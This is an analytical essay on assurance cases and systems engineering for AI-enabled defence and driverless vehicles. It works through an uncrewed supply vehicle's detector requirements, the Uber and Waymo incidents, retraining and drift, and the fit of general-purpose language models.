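*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to structure the argument that a system is good enough for its mission. Kapusta works at MITRE, which published a more general method by Robbins, Eris and colleagues a year earlier. Most of the team works in the Pentagon's AI office.

The top-level claim of every assurance case in this framework is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life. This differs from a pure safety claim because it includes the outcomes. A supply vehicle that never leaves the depot would not satisfy it, even though the vehicle endangers nobody.

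The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Developers describe the mission's needs, the system, its AI components and any misuse they can foresee. They split the top-level claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each needs and how people will review it.
2. **Establish.** They test the system, fix what they find and test again, until the people named in the plan accept the case.
3. **Maintain.** They monitor the system in use, control changes such as retraining, and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

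The team wants a single case because separate reviews can each miss the same problem. Security testers may look only for familiar software weaknesses, while a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both may overlook that an attacker could use a specially designed patch to fool the robot's camera and cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

The framework is still an outline. It doesn't set acceptable levels of performance or risk, prescribe test methods or specify who should do what. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can use it.

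### SEPTAR and requirements from the mission

The SEPTAR framework (Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right), summarised in MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), supplies some of that detail. MITRE's advice on SysML diagrams, covered in an earlier section, is part of this framework.

SEPTAR covers a system's whole life, but its main contribution comes at the start. Before the military buys anything, testers help users and AI specialists write "mission-informed use cases", including negative cases as well as ones where everything goes to plan. The team derives the AI component's requirements from these cases, and testers reuse them to evaluate the finished system.

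Contracts should then require the developer to hand over documents that MITRE calls cards. A data card records where the data came from and who labelled them. A model card covers the model's intended use, measured quality and limits. An evaluation card sets out how testers will assess the model and records the results. Testers treat the model as a subsystem with its own tests, and hold back some data so the developer cannot train on them.

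MITRE worked through three uses: recognising tanks in images, sorting Arabic documents, and suggesting courses of action for battlefield training. In 2023 the Pentagon's test office was looking for four or five programmes to try the framework on. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) later proposed a trustworthiness metric to help testers plan their work. Like the diagram advice, SEPTAR is still supported mostly by its logic.

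### From a supply run to the detector

The uncrewed ground vehicle shows how such a derivation could work. All the numbers here are invented.

| Level | In the example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Keep an outpost supplied for 30 days | Stocks never fall below three days' supply |
| Mission thread | Load, travel, pass people on the track, unload, return | Each load arrives within an hour, and the chance of hitting anyone in the 30 days is at most 1% |
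| Mission engineering thread | The vehicle makes four runs a day and brakes for people in its way | It fails to brake in at most 1 in 60,000 encounters |
| Detector | It reports each person in time to brake | It fails in at most 1 in 6,000 encounters |

The vehicle makes 120 runs in the month. If it has to brake for five people on each run, it has 600 encounters. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the risk in each encounter can be at most 0.01 ÷ 600, or 1 in 60,000. This division is accurate enough while the total risk is small. If the vehicle's independent monitor, described in an earlier section, catches nine in ten of the detector's failures, the detector can fail ten times as often, in 1 of every 6,000 encounters.

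This leaves out brake failures, which would use up part of the 1 per cent, and assumes that glare does not blind the monitor too.

The limit applies to whole encounters rather than single images, so testers don't have to assume that successive frames are independent. By the rule of 3/*p*, they need about 18,000 representative encounters without a failure.

The delivery time sets a second limit on the detector's false-alarm rate, one that safety requirements alone would not have produced. Suppose a trip takes 50 minutes and each false alarm causes a needless stop that adds 30 seconds. The vehicle can make 20 such stops and still arrive within the hour. At ten checks a second, the detector makes 30,000 checks during the trip, so it can raise at most one false alarm in 1,500 checks.

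An engineer can put the safety calculation straight into a SysML version 2 model:

```
requirement def DetectInTime {
    subject detector : PersonDetector;
    attribute acceptedRisk : Real;
    attribute encounters : Real;
    attribute monitorMisses : Real;
    require constraint { detector.failureRate
        <= acceptedRisk / (encounters * monitorMisses) }
}
requirement routineResupply : DetectInTime {
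    attribute redefines acceptedRisk = 0.01;
    attribute redefines encounters = 600;
    attribute redefines monitorMisses = 0.1;
}
```

The first block applies to any mission, and the second contains the values for this one. If planners add runs, they change one number and the detector's limit changes with it.

### The same detector on four missions

Suppose tests show that the detector fails in 1 of every 2,000 encounters. Whether that is good enough depends on what the vehicle has to do.

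| Mission | Encounters | Accepted chance of hitting someone | Detector may fail in | Chance with this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 routine runs on the track | 600 | 1% | 1 in 6,000 | 3% |
| 120 runs through a market | 12,000 | 1% | 1 in 120,000 | 45% |
| One run on the track | 5 | 1% | 1 in 50 | 0.025% |
| 120 runs to a besieged outpost | 600 | 10% | 1 in 600 | 3% |

The detector passes on the single run and the siege, and fails on the routine runs and the market. The market is more dangerous because the vehicle meets twenty times as many people, so anyone who accepts the 1 per cent limit has to accept a stricter requirement there. The siege is as dangerous as the routine runs, and the detector passes there only because a commander decided that supplying the outpost was worth ten times the risk.

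The table also understates the risk of the market runs because it assumes that the failure rate stays the same. In a market, stalls and other people would hide pedestrians, so testers would have to measure the rate again. Engineers can reuse the formula for a different mission, but they can reuse the test results only if the conditions are similar.

### Official guidance in the United States and Britain

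No single US document covers this whole chain. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists more than a dozen documents that applied to software programmes in November 2025. One of these, Instruction 5000.97 from December 2023, sets the Pentagon's policy on digital engineering, which includes the use of system models. The main safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability, and requires a suitable authority to accept each known risk before the system exposes anyone to it.

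The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The AI guidebook and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) give advice on earlier tests, done during development. The department has since taken the name Department of War, and its *DT&E of Software Guidebook* page still listed the AI guidebook in early 2026.

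The AI guidebook questions requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" because they could refer to the best human or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles, described in the previous section, depend on this kind of comparison, with a competent and careful driver as the benchmark. A limit derived from a mission avoids this ambiguity, but someone then has to defend the accepted risk.

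The guidebook is less convincing on the protection of people. One of the performance requirements then mandatory for new military systems covered protecting personnel whom the system might harm. The guidebook concludes that AI is unlikely to have much effect on how engineers derive or test that requirement. This is wrong for the ground vehicle, because the learned detector is the main protection for people on the track.

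In Britain, the central document is JSP 936, whose first part is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). According to *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies, JSP 936 requires the ministry to follow national and international law and five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. It also covers safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life.

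The ministry has written guidance to help suppliers comply. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, suppliers need "system cards" as well as model cards, so that a single document describes the risks and surroundings of the whole system. A system model has a similar purpose, and a supplier that already has one could take much of the card from it.

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic also want to adopt AI faster. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026) stresses how quickly AI is improving and changing warfare. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a think-tank brief, cautions that recent reforms have sped up British procurement but may not have addressed what makes AI different.

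### Scoring a target recogniser

Two American studies from June 2026 test parts of this approach on paper. *Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements* (Fazzini and Herber, 2026) examines what engineers can do when the customer has not supplied requirements. Its example uses notional numbers for close air support, in which aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops.

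The method begins with a written definition of success: support arrives in time, has the intended effect, and creates no unacceptable risk to civilians or friendly troops. It then lists what any solution must do, such as sense, decide and deliver, without naming an aircraft or sensor. Experts rank the qualities that matter most, and a statistical model turns the rankings into weights: 0.329 for survivability, 0.221 for lethality, 0.181 for agility, 0.148 for manoeuvrability and 0.121 for affordability. Multiplying each weight by a score between 0 and 1 and adding the results gives the mission a baseline value of 0.568.

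In Fazzini and Herber's analysis, one candidate technology, automatic target recognition, adds 0.038 to the mission's value. Target recognition is a typical job for a learned component. About three quarters of the added value comes from speed, equivalent on their scale to cutting the time until an attack from 15 minutes to 11. They then calculate a risk score that rises with the benefit and with immaturity, weak evidence, low confidence and difficult integration. The recogniser's risk score is 0.0188, about half its benefit.

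Software that keeps aircraft out of each other's way offers the largest benefit, 0.11, but its risk score is two thirds of that. The method prefers the combination of technologies that makes the mission least complex, and derives the main requirements from it. (One subtraction in the example is wrong, but correcting it moves the final complexity score only from 61.6 to about 62.)

This makes the reasoning easy to follow from the mission to a component, and it makes it easy to see that none of the five weighted qualities measures harm to civilians. The definition of success includes civilians, and the risk of collateral damage counts towards the mission's difficulty, but that difficulty is the same whichever technology the engineers choose. A recogniser that saved time by mistaking more civilians for soldiers would lose points only if those mistakes also counted as failed attacks. Engineers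 using the method could add a measure of civilian harm, but the calculation would not show that one was missing.

### Gaps in the software acquisition pathway

Lugo and Davis study the rules a programme office must follow. They invented a programme for a learned system that recommends targets, and traced it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. For comparison, they did the same with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They then rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

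For the targeting system, only the guidance on testing received the top rating. Guidance on the other four areas (data, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight) was rated partial. The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, so the gaps come mostly from the learned component.

Several of the gaps would break the ground vehicle's chain. The guidance doesn't clearly require programmes to record which data and weights went into each release, so an office might be unable to show that the detector in the field is the one that met the 1-in-6,000 limit. The guidance also has no standard trigger for retraining or renewed approval when performance declines, and no fixed check before development starts to confirm that operators will be able to override the system.

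Lugo and Davis suggest a separate route for AI programmes within the pathway, with these records and checks built in. The Systems Engineering Research Center (2025) reports that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI told a workshop in September 2025 that the office was already working with partners on an AI "sub-pathway". The ratings in Lugo and Davis's study are one author's judgements about imaginary programmes, so they show where the rules are vague, not how often real programmes go wrong.

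### When mission value excuses a shortfall

According to the AI guidebook, as testers learn more about a system, programmes will sometimes accept performance below a required minimum if the system exceeds its targets elsewhere and the mission still succeeds. This is sensible for many properties. For example, a slower vehicle with a longer range may deliver just as much. But the same reasoning could be used to accept more failures to detect pedestrians in exchange for faster deliveries, even though the people on the track may gain nothing from those deliveries.

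Kapusta and colleagues took their definition of a hazard from MIL-STD-882E but replaced its list of harms with a broader term that covers damage to "mission outcomes" as well as to people, property, the environment and society. A late delivery and an injured bystander both count as harms, which makes it easier for a developer to weigh one against the other.

Planners can also change the result by changing what counts as one mission. In the table above, a detector that fails in 1 in 50 encounters is acceptable for a single run. If planners treat the month as 120 separate missions, each with its own 1 per cent limit, they can use that detector for all of them. Every mission then meets its limit, but the chance of hitting someone during the month is about 70 per cent.

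Defenders of the approach can reply that the trade-off exists anyway. No detector is perfect, so any error limit accepts some harm in return for some benefit. The term "unreasonable risk" in an automotive safety case implies the same trade-off without stating it, while a defence assurance case records it and names who accepted it. In Kapusta and colleagues' framework, a system isn't assured until the relevant people have accepted the top-level case. In Britain, each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. If the vehicle hits someone during the siege, investigators can find out who raised the accepted risk to 10 per cent and what the tests had predicted.

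That advantage depends on who signs and who can read the record. Kapusta and colleagues leave it to developers to establish the criteria and procedures for acceptance, so a company could largely set the standard its own case has to meet. Official approval would not guarantee a sound case, since the Nimrod's flawed safety case had it too. Outsiders may also see little of the reasoning. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not public in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a research tool developed with the British defence laboratory Dstl.

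A signature works better when the limit on harming bystanders is separate from the mission's score. Fazzini and Herber's definition of success separates them by requiring that support be timely and also not create unacceptable risk to civilians. Their weighted sum loses this separation, because a high score for speed can make up for a low score on anything else. In a SysML requirement, the limit stays separate because every required constraint has to be true. Engineers could give the ground vehicle one constraint on delivery time and another on the chance of hitting someone in any month, however many missions that month contains. Faster deliveries would then not loosen the limit on risk. A commander could still decide that the siege justified more risk, but would have to change that limit to accept it.

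## Whether the system model can be complete and stay current

A commander who accepts more risk for a siege trusts that the engineers have listed the conditions the vehicle will meet, and that the vehicle carries the detector they tested. All six ways of representing a learned component depend on these two assumptions. An error rate, for instance, applies only to the version that testers tried and the conditions they tried it in. Engineers disagree about whether a list of conditions can ever be complete enough, and whether a system model can stay current when developers keep retraining the component.

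### Why a list might converge

No amount of driving can by itself prove a vehicle safe. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how well learned components perform in particular situations, cites research that proposes organising the evidence by scenario. Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail. For the uncrewed ground vehicle, the functional level might be "a person crosses in front of the vehicle". The logical level adds ranges, such as a walking speed of up to 15 km/h and a distance of 10 to 100 metres. At the concrete level, engineers pick one value from each range so that a simulator can run the scenario.

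The German research project PEGASUS promoted systematic catalogues of such scenarios. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a method in which engineers work through the logical scenarios in simulation, on proving grounds and on real roads. They can then argue that they have tested the vehicle across its whole operational design domain.

*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in a domain. Engineers cannot calculate this directly, because nobody has a list of everything possible. They can only calculate how much of their own list they have tested, and that figure can reach 100 per cent even when the list is incomplete.

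Developers can, however, compare their list with other people's. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600's long lists of prompts encourage developers to consider exceptional conditions. The National Academies suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, since close agreement between their versions would be a sign that the requirements are valid.

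The overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazardous conditions both missed. Suppose one team lists 80 conditions for the ground vehicle, another lists 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second team found 60 per cent of the first team's conditions. If it also found 60 per cent of all conditions, there are about 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so about eight are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they work in the same building.

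### The long tail

The opposing argument is that rare conditions form a long tail, in which each one hardly ever occurs but there are so many that vehicles meet one fairly often. Whether a list of conditions converges then depends on how the rare ones are distributed.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the ground vehicle's encounters initially involve a condition that is not on the list, and that engineers add each condition the first time it occurs. The chance that a condition with frequency *p* has not yet appeared after *n* encounters is about e^(−*pn*). The table shows the share of encounters that would still involve an unlisted condition in two hypothetical cases.

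| Encounters so far | 100 conditions, each in 1 of 10,000 encounters | 10,000 conditions, each in 1 of 1,000,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 0.99% |
| 30,000 | 0.05% | 0.97% |
| 100,000 | Almost none | 0.90% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost none | 0.37% |

In the first case, the engineers have nearly finished after 30,000 encounters, but in the second, more than a third of the problem remains after a million.

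Defenders of lists can reply that engineers need to name only the unusual cases that change what the vehicle has to do. For example, "any obstacle more than 37 centimetres tall" covers sofas, cows and people in carnival costumes. This works well for a lidar monitor but less well for a learned detector, which may group images in ways that no engineer would expect.

The National Academies therefore want each learned component to have its own detector for unfamiliar inputs. But they warn that networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in other features, the network may not detect the difference. Testers can estimate how often this happens only by assuming that the unfamiliar inputs they know about resemble those the vehicle will encounter, and they cannot check that assumption before the vehicle is in service.

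Statistics about the scenarios have a similar weakness. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept. To estimate that risk, they need to know how often each scenario occurs. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) measures how closely the mix of scenarios in a test set matches the mix in the real operating domain, and reports the result as a range. It notes that both mixes often come from the same limited data. If nobody recorded a condition, it is absent from both, and the match looks better than it is.

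### A pedestrian outside a crossing

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

The vehicle's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and finally settled mostly on "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions. It then treated her as stationary or, when the label stayed the same for a moment, as travelling along the next lane, but never as crossing the road.

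The software gave each vehicle or bicycle a likely goal, such as following its lane, but gave none to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted the woman's path from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

All this happened within the conditions that Uber had set for its tests, so a list of those conditions would not have kept the vehicle off that road. The vehicle was on an approved route, below the 45 mph limit, on a dry road, and Uber did not restrict driving at night.

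The description of the software's behaviour left out the possibility that people cross between junctions. It also lacked a contract between the object classifier and the path predictor. The predictor depended on a stable label, but the classifier did not guarantee one.

A better system model would plausibly have exposed both problems. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing away from junctions and were trained for it. An engineer looking for a software requirement to match that training would have found none. A contract check would have caught the unstable labels if somebody had recorded that the prediction relied on stable labels. Uber later simulated the crash with improved software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was the company's own test of a case it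 already knew about, but it suggests that the missing elements mattered.

Much of what went wrong could not have been prevented by any model. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and its own software suppressed hard braking for a second to avoid false alarms. Uber had no corporate safety plan, and it probably would not have maintained the trace links either.

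The Uber crash is poor evidence for the long tail of rare events, since people cross roads between junctions every day. The problem was that Uber had not built what it knew about such pedestrians into the software.

### School buses and a software update

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the flashing ends. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to stop for these buses and then drive past while the lights were still flashing.

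In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

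School buses were on Waymo's list, so completeness in the usual sense was not the problem. What was missing was a rule about which requirement takes precedence when two conflict. In SysML, with invented names, the pair might look like this:

```
requirement def WaitForBus {
    subject car : Taxi;
    assume constraint { car.hasStopped and car.bus.stopArmOut }
    require constraint { car.speed == 0 [m/s] }
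}
requirement def MakeWay {
    subject car : Taxi;
    assume constraint { car.blocksPriorityVehicle }
    require constraint { car.speed > 0 [m/s] }
}
```

If both assumptions are true, the car cannot meet both requirements. Software can find this contradiction without a road test, so a formal model could plausibly have caught the defect. Waymo's engineers may well have had both requirements on record in some form. The older prediction method had kept the conflict from appearing, and with a dependency link from the new method to `MakeWay`, they would have known to retest school-bus scenarios.

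Waymo installed a fix on its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the incidents continued. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the road safety agency NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district documented. Education Week (2026) reported 23 by late January, some of them after the recall.

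At least one of these incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives these findings as preliminary. To cover this case, the system model has to include the assistant as a part of the system that can be wrong. A hazard analysis that included the assistant would almost certainly have considered the possibility of a wrong answer, but it could not have shown how often to expect one.

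In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of whether Waymo's fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March.

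Waymo has responded to other surprises by narrowing the conditions in which its cars may drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo began restricting operations the same day, at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. According to NHTSA, Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it worked on new software, after it emerged that the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways. In both cases the permitted conditions had been too broad. Narrowing them is quick and needs no retraining, but it happens only after a car has handled a condition badly.

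### What one retraining makes stale

The repeated retraining that the National Academies call an "outer loop" keeps extending the list of conditions the component can handle. It also leaves the system model with much evidence about earlier versions of the component that are no longer in use.

Suppose version 4.2 of the ground vehicle's detector sometimes misses people standing against a low sun. The developers add thousands of backlit pictures to the training data and train version 4.3. The vehicle also has the lidar monitor from an earlier section, which reliably detects anyone standing on the track but not someone lying on it. The table gives made-up figures for the true failure rates, along with the limits from the resupply mission.

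| Per 600,000 encounters | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing people the detector misses | 81 | 45 | None |
| Lying people the detector misses | 9 | 15 | None |
| All detector failures | 90 | 60 | 100 |
| Failures the monitor also misses | 9 | 15 | 10 |

Version 4.3 is a third better than the previous version and easily meets its own requirement, but the vehicle now hits more people. The new pictures improved performance in a common case but worsened it in a rare one, where the monitor cannot help.

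The retraining affects the system model as follows:

| Element of the model | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Limits on failures per encounter | Still valid, because they depend on the mission |
| Braking distance and the monitor's 17-metre threshold | Still valid, because they don't depend on the detector |
| Names of the weights and the dataset | Wrong until somebody changes them |
| The claim that the images cover the stated conditions | Needs review, because the mix of images has changed |
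| Test results and the satisfy link | Describe version 4.2 |
| The anomaly detector's threshold | Set for the old training images |
| `monitorMisses = 0.1` | Wrong, because the monitor now misses one failure in four |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. The monitor's miss rate depends on both the monitor and the detector, but an engineer would have little reason to link that rate to the detector's weights when nobody has changed the monitor.

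Rechecking everything after retraining takes a lot of driving. One vehicle would need 30 months to complete the 18,000 failure-free encounters needed to confirm the detector's limit, so a team retraining every month would need 30 vehicles just for testing, unless it could rely on simulation. Teams are therefore tempted to retest only the part that was supposed to improve.

### Configuration control

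Configuration control means keeping an exact record of which versions make up each release, and letting nobody change them without approval. For a learned component, the record has to include the data, labels, training code, weights and test set, as well as the software that converts the model for the vehicle's computer. (An outside supplier who updates a model on its own servers can defeat all of this.)

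If the weights are an attribute of the detector, engineers can make the model itself reveal stale evidence:

```
requirement def CurrentEvidence {
    subject detector : PersonDetector;
    attribute testedWeights : String;
    require constraint { detector.weights == testedWeights }
}
```

When somebody installs version 4.3 and updates the system model, this constraint becomes false and stays false until the testers record new results. The constraint can't catch the change if nobody updates the system model. Engineers can detect a missed update by having each vehicle report a digital fingerprint of its weights file, which a tool compares with the system model every night.

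The Waymo recall shows that such records make a fault easier to trace once somebody has noticed it. Waymo could name the release in which the behaviour first appeared, and it used its records of the software on each car to determine which vehicles were affected, but the records did not stop the August release from going out.

### Watching for drift

A system model can also go out of date when nobody has changed the vehicle. If a lower winter sun raised the share of backlit encounters in the earlier example from 1 to 3 per cent, failures would rise from 5,905 to about 17,700 per million with the same weights and camera. The National Academies describe this as one cause of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used in training and the data encountered in service. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with very different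 patients.

Drift monitoring compares the component's current inputs and outputs with those from testing. The share of backlit images is easy to track because nobody has to label them. The miss rate is much harder to track because a vehicle that fails to detect someone usually has no record that anyone was there.

UL 4600 requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each meant to show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that the standard and related literature give many examples, but that the reason an indicator contributes to safety often goes unstated.

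The ground vehicle shows why the reason matters. A natural indicator would be the number of times the monitor brakes because the detector missed someone. After the retraining, this number falls from 81 to 45 per 600,000 encounters. The vehicle has become more dangerous, even though the drop would look like an improvement. The indicator supports the claim that the detector finds standing people, but it doesn't measure whether the detector finds people lying on the track.

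Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which check whether the indicators themselves work as expected. For the ground vehicle, a team could regularly lay a dummy on the track and record whether anything reacts. The researchers describe their argument pattern as initial work, so it is too early to say how much such checks add.

Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known incident on 22 September 2025, within about a week of the broad deployment. Engineers traced the cause in October after noticing that such events had become more frequent, and the last car received the fix eight weeks after the first incident. At the two million miles a week given in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Evidence also came from outside Waymo, including a media report that prompted NHTSA's investigation and bus cameras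 that recorded the incidents in Austin.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Engineers can update the safety case as measurements arrive from the field. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a DARPA project with this aim. The project uses evidence from development provisionally, then replaces it with measurements from the actual system in its changing surroundings.

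In the ground vehicle's model, `monitorMisses` would start at 0.1 and change as the fleet gathered experience. If it rose above about 0.17, a detector with version 4.3's failure rate would no longer meet the mission's limit, and a tool would flag the claim.

However, the numbers also change by chance. At 600 encounters a month, the vehicle's detector would fail about once in 17 months, so a single vehicle could go for years without producing a useful estimate. Even in a large fleet, few failures would get past both protections. If the safety case were updated automatically after every month without failures, it would gradually become less conservative for no good reason. It seems safer to withdraw a claim automatically based on field data but to require a person's approval before restoring or strengthening one.

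### What the National Academies concluded

The 2025 National Academies report is the most thorough official assessment of whether machine learning is compatible with safety engineering. It concludes that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, which they will have to reconcile. Machine-learning researchers seldom model whole systems or write formal specifications, while safety engineers expect parts that people can interpret, trace and rely on almost completely.

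The report illustrates the gap by comparing error rates. The best image classifier it cites was wrong 3 per cent of the time on a standard test, whereas a common baseline for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion, a rate 30 million times lower. The comparison is rough, because an error on a photograph is not the same as a dangerous failure of a vehicle, but the difference is large enough to support the conclusion that better learning methods alone will not close the gap. Engineers therefore have to design systems that stay safe when the learned part is wrong.

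The committee finds that developers must still redesign components to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operating domain, because current ones rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. One proposal is for developers to set an accuracy target for each scenario in the catalogue and collect enough data to reach it, instead of training for a good average. For the ground vehicle, a separate target for people lying down would have stopped version 4.3.

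The report supports both sides on completeness, since it recommends breaking the operating domain into an exhaustive set of scenarios but also predicts that vehicles will meet things outside that set. It calls for a new engineering discipline, with better tools for specifying data, ways to detect when a network has learned a misleading pattern, and new standards and tests. The report describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Learned components have improved a great deal since then, but higher average scores do not measure how they behave in untested conditions.

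### Observations that would settle the two disputes

The dispute about completeness would be easier to settle if developers published every surprise their vehicles met, and if people who had not written the list of operating conditions sorted them. They would separate listed conditions that the vehicle handled badly from conditions that engineers could reasonably have listed and conditions that nobody would have thought of. They would have to use the list as it stood when each surprise happened. Otherwise, a developer could narrow the operating conditions after a flood and then claim that the flood was outside them.

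None of the events above belongs in the last group, since pedestrians, school buses, floods and roadworks are all familiar. This supports the people who trust lists, but less than it seems to, because investigations and recalls tend to follow behaviour that repeats. A condition that occurs once in a million encounters rarely produces a pattern to investigate.

A better test uses a formula that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised. It estimates the chance that the next encounter will involve a condition nobody has seen by dividing the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number of encounters. After 100,000 encounters in the first imaginary world above, almost no conditions would have been seen exactly once. In the second, about 900 would, which gives the correct chance of 0.9 per cent. A large fleet operator could do this calculation now, if its engineers agreed on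 what counts as one condition.

The dispute about keeping the model current is over whether its links can show which tests to repeat. MITRE's team would use them that way, while Morikawa and Matsubara would revalidate the whole system after any retraining. To test whether the links are reliable enough, a developer could run the full set of tests after each of perhaps 20 retrainings and count the new failures among tests that the links had not flagged. Partial retesting would be reasonable if there were almost none. Even a handful of serious failures would show that the links miss connections like the one between the detector's weights and the monitor's miss rate.

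NHTSA's review of the school-bus fix should provide one real case, since it is meant to establish why Waymo's cars kept passing buses after the update. If the cause was the same conflict between two requirements, Waymo's tests of the fix were inadequate. If the later incidents came mostly from wrong answers by remote assistants, the fix may have worked, but the engineers had not treated those assistants as part of the system.

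## Where general-purpose models do not fit

The learned components described so far each do one job, such as reporting a person or recommending a climb. The remote assistant who misjudged the school bus also had just one question to answer, so engineers can add that role to a system model and estimate how often the answer will be wrong. A general-purpose model is harder to add because it is a large pretrained model, such as a language model, that can do many tasks its developer did not list in advance.

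The second dispute is whether a system model can usefully describe a component that has no such fixed function. Some engineers think it can, because a vehicle uses the general-purpose model for only one task. Others doubt it because they worry about what else the general-purpose model might do when given that task.

### A planner that reads orders

Suppose the army adds a language model to the uncrewed ground vehicle's supply mission. An officer writes an order such as "Take 400 litres of water to the outpost by noon, and stay away from the market while it is open." The model reads the order, consults a map and returns a route, which the driving software follows. The supplier runs the model on its own servers.

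The engineers can reuse the `LearnedComponent` label that marked the person detector:

```
part def OrderPlanner {
    @LearnedComponent {
        modelType = "general-purpose language model";
        trainingData = "not disclosed";
        weights = "supplier release 7";
    }
    attribute release : String;
    attribute instructions : String;
    attribute tools : String;
    port order : TextPort;
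    port route : RoutePort;
}
```

This is valid SysML, because the training-data field can hold any text, including "not disclosed". A fuller entry shows how much is missing:

| Field | What the engineers can enter | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Turn a written supply order into a route | Everything else the model can do |
| Inputs | English text of up to 200 words, and a map | What the text may ask for |
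| Operating conditions | The area on the map, and who may send orders | The range of meanings the model handles well |
| Training data | The supplier's name | What the data contain, and whether they resemble supply orders |
| Error rate | The score on the team's own test orders | The rate in service |
| Version | The release name, the instructions and the tools | Whether the weights behind that name have changed |
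| Permissions | Read the order and the map, return a route | Nothing, if other software enforces these limits |

Permissions are the only field the engineers can complete, because they control what the model can reach.

### Open-ended input

VCAS, the collision-avoidance network, has an operational design domain of 16 entries, and most of its limits are numbers. Camera images are far more varied, but engineers can describe the conditions around a camera in physical terms, such as light and distance. Orders given to a general-purpose model have no comparable physical measure. Engineers can limit an order's length, language and sender, but none of these predicts whether the model will interpret it correctly.

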